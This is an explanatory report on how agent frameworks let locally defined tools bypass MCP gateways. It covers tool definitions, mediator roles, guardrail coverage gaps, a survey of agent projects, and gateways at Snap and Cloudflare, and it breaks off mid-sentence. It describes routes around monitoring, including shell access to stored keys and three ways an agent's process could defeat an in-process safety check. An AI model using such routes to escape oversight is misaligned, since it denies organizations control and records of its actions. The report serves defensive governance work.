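# Locally defined tools in AI agent frameworks, and the governance risk when no mediator controls them

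## How an agent gets its tools and what a mediator controls

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works on a task over many steps and acts on other systems through tools. A tool is code that does something the model cannot do by producing text alone, such as looking up an order, searching the web or sending a payment. Developers usually build agents on an agent framework, a software library that passes requests and results between the model and the tools.

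Organizations that deploy agents often want someone other than the developer to decide which tools an agent gets, and they want to be able to check later how the agent used them. Many connect tools through a standard protocol, chiefly the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and send the traffic through a gateway that filters, authorizes and logs it. But agent frameworks also let developers define tools directly in the agent's code. The model can use these locally defined tools just as well, but neither their definitions nor the calls to them have to pass through the gateway. The governance risk is that an organization may believe it controls and records all of its agents' actions when it controls and records only some of them.

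### The tool-calling loop

A language model takes in text and outputs text. Without tools, it outputs a list of suggested steps, and the user opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email by hand (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). When the model has tools, the framework carries out the steps in a loop.

1. The framework sends the model a request. Besides the user's message and the developer's instructions, the request contains a definition of each available tool.
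2. The model answers either in ordinary prose or with a structured call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of argument values in JSON, a common text format for data.
3. The framework matches the name to a piece of code and runs that code with those arguments. This step is dispatch.
4. The framework adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which produces either another call or a final answer.

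The model itself never runs tools. The definitions in its input affect which calls it is likely to attempt, and the code at dispatch determines what happens to those calls. If an administrator removes a tool's definition from the request but the framework still holds the tool's code, the tool no longer appears in the model's input, but a call that happens to use its name could still run unless a check stops it.

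Some products now search a catalogue of tools and load a definition only when a task needs it, instead of including every definition in every request. According to Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims that this can cut input text by more than 85% in set-ups with several servers. The tools loaded for a model may therefore change during a single task, so a list reviewed at launch is only a rough guide to them.

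### What a tool definition contains

Here is a complete definition, in MCP's format, of an invented tool that refunds a customer:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "title": "Issue refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer for one order, to the original payment method. Confirm the order number first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
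        "description": "Order number, e.g. A-10442"
      },
      "amount_cents": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Amount to refund, in euro cents"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "refund_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["refund_id"]
  }
}
```

The model's call includes the tool's `name`, which dispatch uses to find the code. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that sets this format, states that a name should be unique within one server but that two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. Software that merges their lists should distinguish the two, for example with a prefix. The `title` is for display to people. The `description` is ordinary prose and provides most of the information the model has for selecting a tool.

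The `inputSchema` defines the format of the arguments in JSON Schema, a notation for describing what data is allowed. Here, the tool requires two arguments, a string and a whole number. The optional `outputSchema` does the same for the result. A definition may also include icons, and annotations that describe the tool's behavior. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

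None of these fields records who owns the tool, who approved it or which agents may call it. The schema can rule out an amount written in words and could set a fixed maximum, but it cannot limit each refund to what the customer paid for that order, such as 40 euros. The format also doesn't tie the description to the code behind it, so a developer could change what `issue_refund` does without changing the definition.

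### The Model Context Protocol

Developers gave models tools well before any shared protocol existed. LangChain, an agent framework from late 2022, and its rivals each had their own way to describe a tool. In 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, in which a developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a schema and a description, and the model outputs a call in JSON. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh et al., 2025) traces this history and identifies two weaknesses: developers had to re-initialize an agent whenever a tool was added or its schema changed, and each framework handled access control in its own ad hoc way.

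Building separate connectors also duplicated work. According to @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, a Japanese trade article, *n* models and *m* services need *n* × *m* separate connectors, while a shared protocol brings the number closer to *n* + *m*. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 to reduce this duplication, and in December 2025 donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation.

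Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the roles of hosts, clients and servers in MCP. The host is the application that contains the agent and holds the full conversation. For each server, the host creates one client, which communicates only with that server. The server offers the tools and should receive only the information it needs for its own job. The host is responsible for security policy, consent and the user's authorization decisions. When a company builds its own agents, the host is normally the developer's software, so by default the protocol leaves much of the control with the developer, whom a mediator is supposed to check.

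A client finds and uses a server's tools mainly through two requests. It sends `tools/list` to get the tool definitions, which the host then places in the model's input. It sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns the result, with a flag if the tool failed. A server may return different lists to different callers, depending on the permissions that come with the request. Each list also has a suggested lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example, during which a client can reuse its copy. A tool that an administrator has withdrawn may therefore remain in the model's input for a while, and during that time the only way to prevent its use is to refuse the call.

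MCP requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, but only recommends ("should") that a human be able to deny a tool call. Son (2026) observes in *Governed MCP* that no rule in the protocol obliges a host to run a safety check before it invokes a tool.

Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Overview* (2026) of transports defines two standard ways to send messages. In the local form, stdio, the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text through standard input and output. In the remote form, Streamable HTTP, each message is an ordinary web request to a single address. MCP's authorization rules do not apply to stdio, as the glossary of Zuplo, a gateway vendor, notes, and a local server should instead take its credentials from its environment. A stdio exchange also never crosses a network, so a network proxy cannot inspect it.

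The specification current in late 2026 is dated 2026-07-28. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one, with further releases every six months. Earlier versions opened each connection with a handshake and could maintain a session. The July version removed both, and every request now carries the protocol version and client capabilities. Remote requests must also state the method and the tool's name in HTTP headers, the short labelled lines before a message's body. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes this as a way for gateways to authorize calls without parsing the body.

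A server can also have selected arguments copied into headers, but only if they are strings, whole numbers or true-or-false values. The refund amount above qualifies because it is a whole number of cents rather than a decimal amount in euros. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds conventions for trace identifiers, which operators can use to link the log entries that one call leaves in several systems. These changes make MCP traffic easier to mediate than it was a year earlier, but they do not affect tools that do not use MCP.

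### Three jobs for a mediator

A mediator is a component that sits between an agent and its tools and is controlled by someone other than the agent's developer. It can control which tool definitions reach the model, allow or refuse calls, and keep a record of both. A component can do any of these without the others. For example, a filter on `tools/list` keeps definitions out of the model's input but may not check calls at all. A proxy that examines each `tools/call` can block a payment while the model still receives every description the servers send, and a log can record definitions and calls without blocking either.

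The second job includes capability gating, which means deciding which tools an agent has at all. For example, a customer-service agent gets `issue_refund`, but an agent that drafts marketing copy does not. Capability gating doesn't check a tool's arguments, so if it allows `issue_refund`, it allows a refund of 4,000 euros as well as one of 40 euros.

Per-call authorization means deciding whether a particular call, with its actual argument values, may go ahead. Suppose the model calls `issue_refund` with order A-10442 and 4,000 cents. A mediator needs to know what the customer paid, whether the order belongs to the person in the conversation, and whether an earlier refund has already gone out, and the call contains none of these facts. The tool design guidance in the Model Context Protocol specification has a similar example, in which the model passes a shopping basket's identifier from call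 to call. The identifier doesn't prove that the caller has a right to the basket, so a server with authenticated users should check this on every call.

Son's design runs the mediator inside the kernel of an experimental operating system and has both kinds of check. Each agent belongs to one of four trust tiers and each tool has a minimum tier, so an agent of unknown origin cannot run shell commands, whatever the arguments. This is gating, although the check happens when the agent calls the tool, not when the model receives its tool list. A later stage applies rules that depend on the arguments. One rule bars agents in the lowest tier from posting data to private network addresses, though they can post elsewhere.

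Checking calls one at a time can miss a harmful sequence made up of steps that are harmless on their own. Son gives the example of an agent that reads a password file and then posts to a web address. Similarly, twenty refunds of 40 euros would each pass a limit of 50. A mediator can catch such sequences only if it checks earlier calls, so it needs a record of them for authorization as well as for later investigation.

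The designer of a mediator also chooses what to record. Each entry in Son's log holds the time, the agent, the tool's name, the verdict, the stage that produced it, a hash (a short fingerprint) of the arguments and a hash of the previous entry. The hash of the previous entry exposes tampering, because a changed entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one, though the chain restarts at every reboot. An auditor can use the hash of the arguments to confirm a suspected value, but can't read the size of a refund from the log.

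### The classical standard

Computer security researchers faced this problem half a century ago, with programs in place of agents and files in place of tools. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that stands between every program and everything the program might use. The monitor must be tamper-proof, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works.

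Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the second requirement one of their eight design principles in 1975, calling it complete mediation. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* reproduces their wording: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This is the classical argument for checking each call. Another of the eight, least privilege, holds that a program should operate with only the privileges its job requires, and is the classical argument for capability gating.

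The standard is hard to meet even under good conditions. Son wrote the whole operating system and tried to close every route from agent to resource. The first version of his paper claimed full mediation of 123 paths. The revised version withdraws that figure and lists 59, including six system calls that reach resources without passing through the gateway. These are one researcher's measurements of his own system, but the admission is easier to believe because it counts against his interest. A company whose teams build agents on several frameworks starts from a much worse position, because nobody there has a list of the paths.

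Anderson's other requirements, that a mediator be tamperproof and small enough to test completely, are also hard to meet. If a check runs as a library inside the agent's own process, any code in that process can tamper with it. The main semantic check in Son's gateway is itself a language model, with seven or eight billion parameters in the versions he timed, and nobody can test such a component completely, even if the code around it is small. People can verify simple rules, but these miss much of what makes a call harmful, so anyone who builds a mediator for agents has to give up some verifiability or some coverage.

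The old texts also largely leave out one of the three jobs, controlling which tool descriptions reach the model. They deal with access, such as when a program tries to read a file and the monitor allows or denies it. A tool description can influence a model without any access taking place, because its text is in the model's input and may affect how the model uses its other tools. Even a monitor that checked every call perfectly would still let that text in.

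Son argues that MCP is the natural place for control because every tool call passes through the same protocol method in any framework, so developers cannot avoid the check by switching frameworks. This is true for tools behind MCP, but a function in the agent's own code needs no protocol message. The framework puts the function's definition into the model's input and dispatches the call within the same program. A mediator could instead work where the framework assembles the request, at dispatch, in the operating system, or at the payment service that moves the money. Each of these points catches some calls that the others miss, but only a mediator at the first point, where the request is assembled, can control what the model reads.

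## How locally defined tools leave the mediated path

Consider an invented online shop that uses an agent to answer its customers. The shop runs an MCP gateway, and its security team assumes that every agent reaches company systems through it. The agent's developer added five tools over several months, each in whatever way took the least work:

- `lookup_order` returns what a customer bought, what it cost and where the parcel is. The orders team offers this tool on an MCP server, and the agent connects to that server through the gateway.
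- `issue_refund` sends money back to a customer. It is a function in the agent's own code, and the agent's configuration holds a key to the shop's payments account.
- `create_return_label` orders a prepaid label from a courier. The developer attached the courier's web API directly.
- `web_search` is a hosted tool, which means that the model provider runs it on its own servers.
- `shell` runs commands on the machine where the agent runs. It came with the framework.

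Framework tutorials present a mix of remote and local tools as normal. The sample code in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* combines a hosted web search with a local function that writes to a database. *Lesson 3* of the course for Strands Agents, an agent framework, builds a coding assistant by putting a remote MCP server, a file editor and a shell in the same tool list.

Developers also mix routes because MCP servers often don't offer everything an application can do. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang et al., 2025) tested an agent on 201 tasks in ten desktop programs. With MCP tools alone, it completed 43% of the tasks. A command line raised this to 53%, and control of the mouse, keyboard and screen raised it to 75%. In the runs without screen control, nearly half of the failures occurred because the MCP servers lacked a needed function. The model dates from early 2025 and volunteers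 wrote many of the servers, so the gap may have narrowed.

### From definition to side effect

A customer writes to the shop that the lamp in order A-10442 arrived broken and asks for the 40 euros back. The agent could use any of its tools to respond.

The orders team wrote the definition of `lookup_order`. When the agent starts, its MCP client requests the tool list from the gateway, which can remove definitions that this agent should not have. When the model generates a call to `lookup_order`, the client sends it to the gateway, which checks it, logs it and forwards it to the orders server. The server reads the database with a credential that the agent never holds. At each step, someone other than the agent's developer can intervene.

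The refund tool, by contrast, is a local function. Frameworks can usually build a tool definition from the function itself. *ToolRegistry* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) describes an open-source library for managing tools that generates the schema from the function's name, parameter types and documentation comment. When the model asks for a refund of 4,000 cents, dispatch runs the function inside the agent's process. The function reads the payments key and sends a web request to the payments company, which returns the money. None of this passes through the gateway, so the gateway cannot filter, refuse or log it.

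The web request does leave the machine, though, so an ordinary network proxy could record that the agent contacted the payments company. That record would normally lack the amount, because such requests are encrypted. The payments company logs the amount under the shop's key, but if other agents and the accounts department use the same key, the log doesn't distinguish their refunds from this one. The log also contains nothing about the conversation that led to the refund.

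The developer created `create_return_label` by giving the framework an OpenAPI description of the courier's service. OpenAPI is a standard format for describing web APIs, and Ding and Stevens's library turns the operations in such a document into tools. A developer who only wanted return labels may also get a tool that cancels shipments, unless they remove it. The courier wrote the tools' names and descriptions, and if the agent reloads the document at every start, the courier can change what the model reads without anyone at the shop editing a file. The calls go straight from the agent to the courier, with an API key that the shop stores alongside the agent.

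With `web_search`, the shop runs no tool code. The developer enables the tool, and the provider supplies the definition, runs the search while the model prepares its answer, and returns the search results and the answer together. The framework never dispatches the call, so a check at dispatch would miss it too. A search can still send information out of the company, for example if the model puts the customer's address into the query. The provider holds the full record and decides how much of it to give the shop.

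The `shell` tool takes one string, the command to run, so its schema shows almost nothing about what a call can do. Strands Agents warns that tools run with the permissions of the program that hosts them, so an agent with a shell has access to the machine. In the shop's case, that program also holds the payments key. An access list that shows `issue_refund` as the only tool able to move money would be wrong if shell commands can read the key from the program's configuration.

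Where a shell runs can also depend on a setting. OpenAI documents two options for the shell tool in its Agents SDK, an agent framework. The developer can supply a local shell or run the tool in a container, a sealed-off environment hosted by OpenAI. The model can issue the same command in both cases, but the files, credentials and logs involved are different.

| Tool | Who wrote the definition | Who can change it | Where the call runs | Whose credential it uses | Which log records it |
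|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | Orders team | Orders team; gateway administrators can withhold it | Orders team's server, through the gateway | The orders server's database account | Gateway log and server log |
| `issue_refund` | Agent's developer | Agent's developer, with any code release | Agent's process, then the payments company | The shop's payments key, stored with the agent | Payments company's log; an agent log if the developer wrote one |
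| `create_return_label` | Courier | Courier or agent's developer | Courier's servers | The shop's courier key, stored with the agent | Courier's log; an agent log if the developer wrote one |
| `web_search` | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider's servers | The shop's account with the model provider | Model provider's log |
| `shell` | Framework's authors | Framework's authors, with a new version, or agent's developer | The machine that runs the agent | Whatever the agent's process can use | Operating system's log, if an administrator turned on command auditing |

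The gateway appears in just one of the five rows, which is for a tool that only reads orders. The security team can reconstruct some of the other calls afterwards, but it needs help from a payments company, a courier, a model provider and the developer.

### One list for the model

The model receives the five tools as a single list. In Yan and colleagues' test system, which extends a demonstration agent from Anthropic, the agent starts by connecting to its MCP servers and fetching the name, description and schema of each tool. It then converts these to the format that Anthropic's API expects, which its local tools also use. To call an MCP tool, the model produces a name and arguments exactly as it would for the local command line. Only the client code treats the two calls differently, because it has to send the MCP call to a server. The client returns both results in the same kind of object,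 so the model can't infer the route from the result either.

Ding and Stevens's library does the same with more types of tools, converting Python functions, MCP tools, OpenAPI operations and LangChain tools into one kind of object. It runs Python functions in the agent's process or a subprocess, and sends remote calls over the network or another channel the server uses. It records each tool's source in the object's metadata, so someone who can inspect the running program could recover the source. However, the definition sent to the model has no standard field for it.

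A tool's name sometimes hints at where the tool comes from. Strands Agents can add a prefix to the names of all tools from one MCP server, but the developer chooses the prefix and could give a local function the same one. Hosted tools are a partial exception, because developers usually enable them by type, and a person reading the request can recognise them from the type.

This limits what the shop can achieve with instructions. If the security team adds "use only tools that go through the gateway" to the agent's prompt, the model lacks the information to follow it. If the team asks the agent which tools it has, it may get an accurate list of names, but not of the routes the calls take. Someone reading a captured request has nearly the same problem, and would need the agent's code and configuration, or a record of where its calls go, to identify the routes.

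### MCP servers that a gateway may never reach

The shop could require every tool to use MCP. This would standardise the messages, but they could still bypass the gateway.

Suppose the developer moves `issue_refund` into a small, separate MCP server, which the agent starts on the same machine and reaches over stdio, the protocol's local transport. The refund tool now complies with the new rule, but the payments key is still on the agent's machine and the gateway's log still contains no refunds. Such local servers are common. In MCPWorld, a configuration file gives the command that starts each server, and the client typically connects to it over stdio. The Strands Agents course starts a server for Amazon's cloud prices the same way.

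Because the server is now a separate program, a company could put a relay between it and the agent to check and log each message, as a gateway does on the network. The relay would count as a mediator only if someone other than the developer controlled the configuration that starts it.

A local server runs on the company's machine, but it can also come from an outside publisher, who then writes the tool definitions that the model reads. The command in the Strands Agents example specifies the latest version of the price server's package, so the publisher can change those definitions between one start and the next.

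A developer can also run an MCP server inside the agent's own process, where client and server exchange messages through memory. The definitions and calls keep MCP's format, which makes it easier to move the server elsewhere later. For the purposes of control, however, such a server is a local function, because it shares the agent's memory and credentials and no boundary separates it from the rest of the agent's code. A mediator would have to work inside the framework or intercept the process's requests for outside resources, such as files or network connections.

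Even connections to remote MCP servers can bypass the gateway. In the Strands Agents example, the agent connects directly to the first server, which is public, at its web address. The connection goes through a company's gateway only if the developer enters the gateway's address instead, or if the company's network blocks direct connections. Some model providers also offer hosted MCP, in which the provider's servers connect to the MCP server for the agent. That traffic need not enter the company's network, although the developer could give the provider the address of a gateway that accepts outside connections.

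An inventory that records only whether a tool uses MCP would therefore put `lookup_order` and the new refund server in the same category. To separate them, the inventory would also need to record who starts each server and which address the agent connects to.

Developers can also filter tools themselves. In Strands Agents, a setting on the MCP client restricts which of a server's tools the agent gets, as a gateway does when it filters a tool list. This helps a careful developer, but it gives the security team no independent control because the developer sets it and can remove it.

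A local tool can also be moved onto the mediated path. Ding and Stevens's software includes a package that publishes existing Python functions as an MCP server or a web API. The shop could use something similar to run the same refund function on a separate machine behind the gateway, and take the payments key away from the agent. Whether a tool is mediated depends on where it runs and how the agent reaches it, and its author can often change both without rewriting the tool.

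### Uneven coverage inside one framework

A framework assembles the model's requests and dispatches most tool calls, so it seems a natural place to check tools that a gateway misses. OpenAI's Agents SDK has a feature for this, but it covers only some types of tools.

The SDK's guardrails are checks that the developer writes. An input guardrail examines the user's message, and an output guardrail examines the final answer. A tool guardrail runs before or after each call to one tool. Before a call, it can let the call proceed, skip it and give the model a message instead, or stop the run with an error. A guardrail on the refund tool could compare the requested amount with the price of the order.

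An input guardrail is a poor substitute because it runs only for the first agent in a workflow and, by default, at the same time as the model. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a page of the JavaScript documentation, warns that tools may already have run by the time this check fails. In the shop's case, the agent could have sent the refund before the guardrail rejected the customer's message. The developer can make the model wait for the check, but this slows the answer.

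In March 2026, the same page limited tool guardrails to functions that the developer creates with the SDK's `tool()` helper. This excluded hosted tools and three built-in tools, which control a computer, run shell commands and edit files. By May, OpenAI had listed two more exceptions in the Japanese edition. The first was handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. The model requests a handoff much as it requests a tool, but the SDK processes it separately. The second was agents that a developer wraps as tools for another agent, because the SDK offered no direct way to attach a tool guardrail to them. Both exceptions may already have applied in March, when the page didn't list them.

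The Python version had nearly the same boundaries. SkillShield's *The Guardrail Model*, an unofficial guide from April 2026, reports that tool guardrails do not cover hosted tools such as web search, file search, hosted MCP, the code interpreter and image generation. It reports the same gap for the built-in shell and computer tools, handoffs, and agents wrapped as tools.

Arcjet, a company that sells runtime checks for agents, reviewed OpenAI's SDK documentation for both Python and JavaScript on 25 September 2026. It reports that tool guardrails now also apply to tools from local MCP servers, if those servers' configuration includes the guardrails. The helper functions it names in this passage belong to the JavaScript version, so its review doesn't establish that Python has changed in the same way. Arcjet has a commercial interest in the remaining gaps but little reason to invent this improvement,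 since it concedes that its own product for the SDK doesn't cover MCP servers.

| Type of tool | JavaScript: can a tool guardrail cover it? | Python: can a tool guardrail cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Function that the developer wrote | Yes | Yes |
| Tool from a local MCP server | Yes, if the server's configuration includes it | Not established |
| Tool from hosted MCP | No | No |
| Web search and other hosted tools | No | No |
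| Built-in shell, computer control and file editing | No | No |
| Handoff to another agent | No | No |
| Another agent, wrapped as a tool | No direct option as of May 2026 | No direct option as of April 2026 |

If the shop had built its agent on this SDK, the refund function could have a guardrail even though the gateway never receives its calls. The courier's API could have one too, if the developer wrapped it in functions. The order lookup already goes through the gateway. Neither control covers the web search or the built-in shell. A developer who wrote their own shell function with `tool()` could attach a guardrail to it, even though it would run the same commands as the built-in one. Coverage depends on how the developer declared a tool and is a poor guide to how much damage the tool could do.

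The SDK has another control that covers more types of tools. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Guardrails and human review*, a developer can require approval before side effects such as cancellations, shell commands and sensitive MCP actions. The SDK then pauses the run, saves its state and continues once the application has approved or rejected the call. The application can make this decision without involving a person. OpenAI's own sample code prints the name of each pending call and approves all of them in a loop. An auditor who finds approvals switched on would therefore still have to check how the application handles them.

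Guardrails and approvals are part of the agent's code, where the developer can change or remove them, so neither is a mediator on its own. Arcjet's product lets a security team set the policy for each tool from a separate console and records every decision, but the developer still has to wrap each function, and unwrapped functions go unchecked. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, which is sensible but also leaves the task with the developer.

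### How common local definition is

Defining tools in an agent's own code is not rare. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 public agent projects from a list fixed on 23 March 2026. Wei uses "harness" loosely to mean all the software around the model, including whatever manages its tools. Wei gave each project one label for the main way it handles tools.

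| Wei's label | How the project handles tools | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Code adds each tool to a list inside the program | 24 | 34.3% |
| MCP-first | The program finds and connects tools through MCP | 10 | 14.3% |
| Minimalist | Tools are hard-coded, with no way to add more | 8 | 11.4% |
| Decorator-driven | A short marker above a function makes it a tool | 7 | 10.0% |
| Plugin ecosystem | Users load tools as versioned plugins | 7 | 10.0% |
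| Declarative | Configuration files define the tools | 6 | 8.6% |
| Enterprise | Tool management includes versions, security and policy controls | 6 | 8.6% |
| Delegation or proxy | External services or proxy agents carry out the work | 2 | 2.9% |

Wei's "registry" is a data structure inside the program. A security team might maintain a different kind of tool registry, which records an owner, a version and a set of permissions for each approved tool. A project can have Wei's kind of registry even if nobody has thought about keeping a security registry.

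The share of projects that define tools locally depends on which labels one counts. The clearest cases, the hard-coded and decorator-driven projects, make up 15 of the 70, or 21%. Developers who use an in-program registry or configuration files also normally keep their definitions with the agent, and including their projects raises the total to 45, or 64%. Only ten projects rely mainly on MCP. Plugin and enterprise systems could define tools locally or elsewhere. The two delegation or proxy projects can't be assumed to have mediated tools, because Wei's label doesn't require that anyone other than the developer control the proxy.

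Wei used language-model agents to search the code and collect evidence under a fixed procedure, while human researchers checked the cited files and made the final judgments. For large projects, they read only samples of the code. In an audit of 15 projects, the human reviewers initially agreed on 94% of the entries. Wei doesn't correct that figure for chance agreement, which can be high when most projects share the same answer.

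Some of Wei's other statistics are hard to reconcile with the tables. Wei reports a "support" of 0.62 for MCP-first tools together with strong tool discovery, and defines support as the fraction of projects that have both features. Only 14.3% of the projects are MCP-first, so the support cannot exceed 0.143. The claims about which features go together therefore deserve less weight. The table of tool patterns doesn't depend on this calculation, and its counts add up to 70.

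A bigger limitation is that a single label per project hides mixtures of routes. The shop's agent would get one label although it has tools on five routes. An MCP-first project may also include a built-in shell, and a project with an in-program registry may fill it with tools from MCP servers. The label also doesn't show whether tool calls are mediated. An MCP-first agent may run all its servers locally, beyond the reach of a network gateway, while a hard-coded function may call a service that checks every request.

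The sample is also weak evidence about the agents that companies deploy. All but three of the projects are open-source repositories, and many are coding or personal assistants. Wei identifies sixteen as variants or relatives of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own machines, and projects with a common origin may share design choices. The list omits LangChain, LlamaIndex and the OpenAI Agents SDK, which many developers use to build agents. Each project counts once, regardless of how many people use it. Wei acknowledges that commercial systems and companies' internal systems may differ. The count supports the claim that local definition is a standard pattern in public agent software, but it does not show how many tools in deployed agents bypass a mediator.

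Wei also recorded what kind of audit trail each of the 70 projects keeps, since a company often has no other record of what a locally defined tool did. About 40% of the projects had no explicit trail of security events, and about 35% had only basic text logs. About 20% kept structured records of who did what and when, and about 5% had logs designed to expose tampering. If the shop had built its agent on a project without a trail and added no logging of its own, the only record of the 40-euro refund would be at the payments company.

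## The case for routing every tool through one protocol and a gateway

The shop's security team could reduce its five routes to one. The shop would put every tool behind an MCP server, have every agent reach those servers through the gateway, and close the other routes.

The main argument for routing every tool through one protocol and a gateway is that it saves repeated work. A company with agents on four frameworks would otherwise have to write and maintain its checks four times. With MCP, one gateway can check the calls from all four, which is why Son prefers to put controls in the protocol rather than in the framework.

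The same reasoning favors sharing controls across servers instead of building them into each one. In *WriteGuard*, Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain how Cloudflare, a network and security company, controls the changes that agents make to its internal systems. Cloudflare needed the same controls on its servers for GitLab (where it keeps code), its ticket system and its wiki, and on every server it added later. Building a separate version for each would have taken more work and led to inconsistent behavior.

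A gateway also runs outside the agent's process. Son lists three ways a program can defeat a safety library it has loaded: skipping the check, replacing the library's functions, or changing the verdict before acting on it. None requires a bug in the library. An agent can't do any of this to a gateway on another machine unless it first breaks into that machine.

Central rules are also quick to change. If the refund tool turned out to have a flaw, an administrator could immediately block all agents from calling it, without waiting for each developer to release new code.

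### How a gateway handles the two main requests

*Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes detailed rules for gateways and similar software. Suppose the shop has moved its refund function to a payments server behind the gateway, next to the orders server. Under these rules, a request to list tools would go roughly as follows.

1. The gateway identifies the caller.
2. It asks every working server for its tools, or uses a stored copy of the list.
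3. It adds a server name to each tool's name, so that two servers can offer tools with the same name. The agent would see `orders__lookup_order` and `payments__issue_refund`.
4. It removes the tools that this caller may not use.
5. If the list is still long, it can send a short selection and a search tool for finding the rest.
6. It returns one combined list, which the agent's software places in the model's input.

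The gateway then has to handle the call.

1. It identifies the caller again.
2. It splits the tool's name at the first double underscore to find the server, and refuses any name that doesn't lead to exactly one server.
3. It checks whether the caller may use the tool. It can also check the arguments and limit how often the caller uses the tool.
4. It adds the credential that the server requires, which the agent never sees.
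5. It forwards the call under the tool's original name.
6. It returns the result, and can first apply rules to that too, such as removing personal data.
7. It records its decision.

Gaikwad also forbids a gateway from automatically repeating a failed call that may have side effects, unless the tool's definition marks it as safe to repeat. Otherwise, if the payments server sent the 40 euros but its reply got lost, the gateway might send another 40.

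*Per-Role Tool Catalogs for Your MCP Server* (Davies, 2026) describes how Zuplo's gateway uses a single list of allowed tools to control both which tools are shown and which can be called. A direct call to a hidden tool gets a "not found" error without reaching the server. Any tool the server's owner adds later stays hidden until an administrator allows it. A company can also create two routes to the same server, one with only tools that read data and one that also includes tools that write it, and admit people to each according to their group in the company directory.

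Determining whether a particular call is harmful is much harder than checking a list. Son's gateway first checks the call's format, the agent's trust tier and the rate of calls, then searches the arguments for suspicious text. Next, a language model assesses whether the call is dangerous, and finally the gateway applies twelve fixed rules. A refusal at any stage ends the process.

Son tested the gateway on 101 calls, 37 of which he had labelled dangerous. The full gateway blocked 30 of the 37 and wrongly blocked 9 of the 64 harmless calls. Without the language model, it caught only 10 of the 37. The test set is small, and Son wrote both the gateway and the labels, but the drop suggests that simple rules would miss many harmful calls. The model also limits the gateway to about 2.8 calls per second, because it handles one check at a time and each takes about 358 milliseconds on a desktop processor.

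### Gateways at Snap and Cloudflare

Snap, the company that makes Snapchat, runs more than 60 MCP servers and over 1,100 tools behind one gateway, according to its paper *MCP Gateway*. In the week ending 11 October 2026, employees and Casper, an in-house agent that acts on their behalf, made about 1.6 million calls through it. Automated programs with their own accounts made several million more.

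The 1.6 million calls alone average 2.6 per second. Son's prototype could barely keep up with that average on its one processor, and would fall behind at busy times. A company of this size would need much more hardware to run such a model on every call, or would have to run the model only for the riskiest tools.

Snap's early tests exposed a problem with identity. One of its first MCP servers worked on an engineer's own machine, but calls failed when Snap connected it to a central gateway. Each of Snap's internal services could identify only the service that had called it directly, so the last service in the chain identified the caller as the MCP server's account instead of the engineer, and rejected the call. In another test, an agent submitted a code change for an engineer, and the change appeared under the name of the agent's GitHub app.

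The refused call did no damage, but if the server's account had held broad permissions, the call would have succeeded for any engineer, including one without access to the service.

At Snap, these calls now carry a token that identifies both the original requester and the agent. Only a few trusted services can obtain a token that identifies someone else as the requester, and they must first check who that person is. For requests through Slack, a workplace chat service, this includes checking Slack's signature on the message.

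When an agent calls a restricted tool for a person, the gateway allows the call only if both have access. Casper can't use a tool restricted to one team on behalf of someone outside that team. Employees also can't use Casper to run a tool it hasn't been granted, even if they could run the tool themselves. A new agent starts with read-only permissions, and both its team and the tool's owner must approve its access to any destructive tool.

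Cloudflare's agents, by contrast, use the employee's own permissions, because separate accounts would add a second set of permissions to manage and blur who is responsible. Cloudflare instead gives each tool a risk level and can turn it on or off. It has turned off the tool that merges code changes, because a merge usually starts a deployment and Cloudflare wants a person to make that decision. It labels smaller changes, such as comments, to identify the agent.

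Cloudflare's single internal portal connects 27 MCP servers, up from 13 in April 2026. Roe-Meschke and Johnson write that the company could not rely on controls in the agents' own software because those controls differ between products and users can turn them off. Cloudflare has a commercial reason to stress this point, since it is preparing to sell its system, but OpenAI's uneven guardrails support the claim.

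The two deployments show that large companies can run a shared gateway and that employees will use it. Snap's experience also suggests that a gateway can be easier for developers. Before Snap had one, employees ran servers in containers on their own machines, which became hard to manage beyond about ten servers. In the summer of 2026, one team created a new server, connected it to the gateway within a week and gave Casper access at the same time. But Snap's figure of 1.6 million counts only calls that reached the gateway, so it can't show what share of the agents' actions bypassed it.

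### No common rules for gateways

Gaikwad starts his proposal by observing that no specification defines how software between an agent and its tools must behave. He examined twelve such products and projects in early 2026. Each handled name clashes, credentials and failures in its own way, and a company could not swap one for another without changing the configuration of its agents or servers. The twelve are a convenience sample of public projects, but they show that "gateway" does not refer to one standard set of controls.

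The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document used by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is still far from being a standard. Gaikwad submitted it as an individual in August 2026, and it expires in February 2027 unless he renews it. A separate Internet-Draft argues that systems with several vendors or administrative domains need gateways. Gateway makers don't have to follow either document.

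A gateway can also misjudge the traffic that does pass through it. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes three cases in which older versions of agentgateway, an open-source gateway, checked something different from what the server received:

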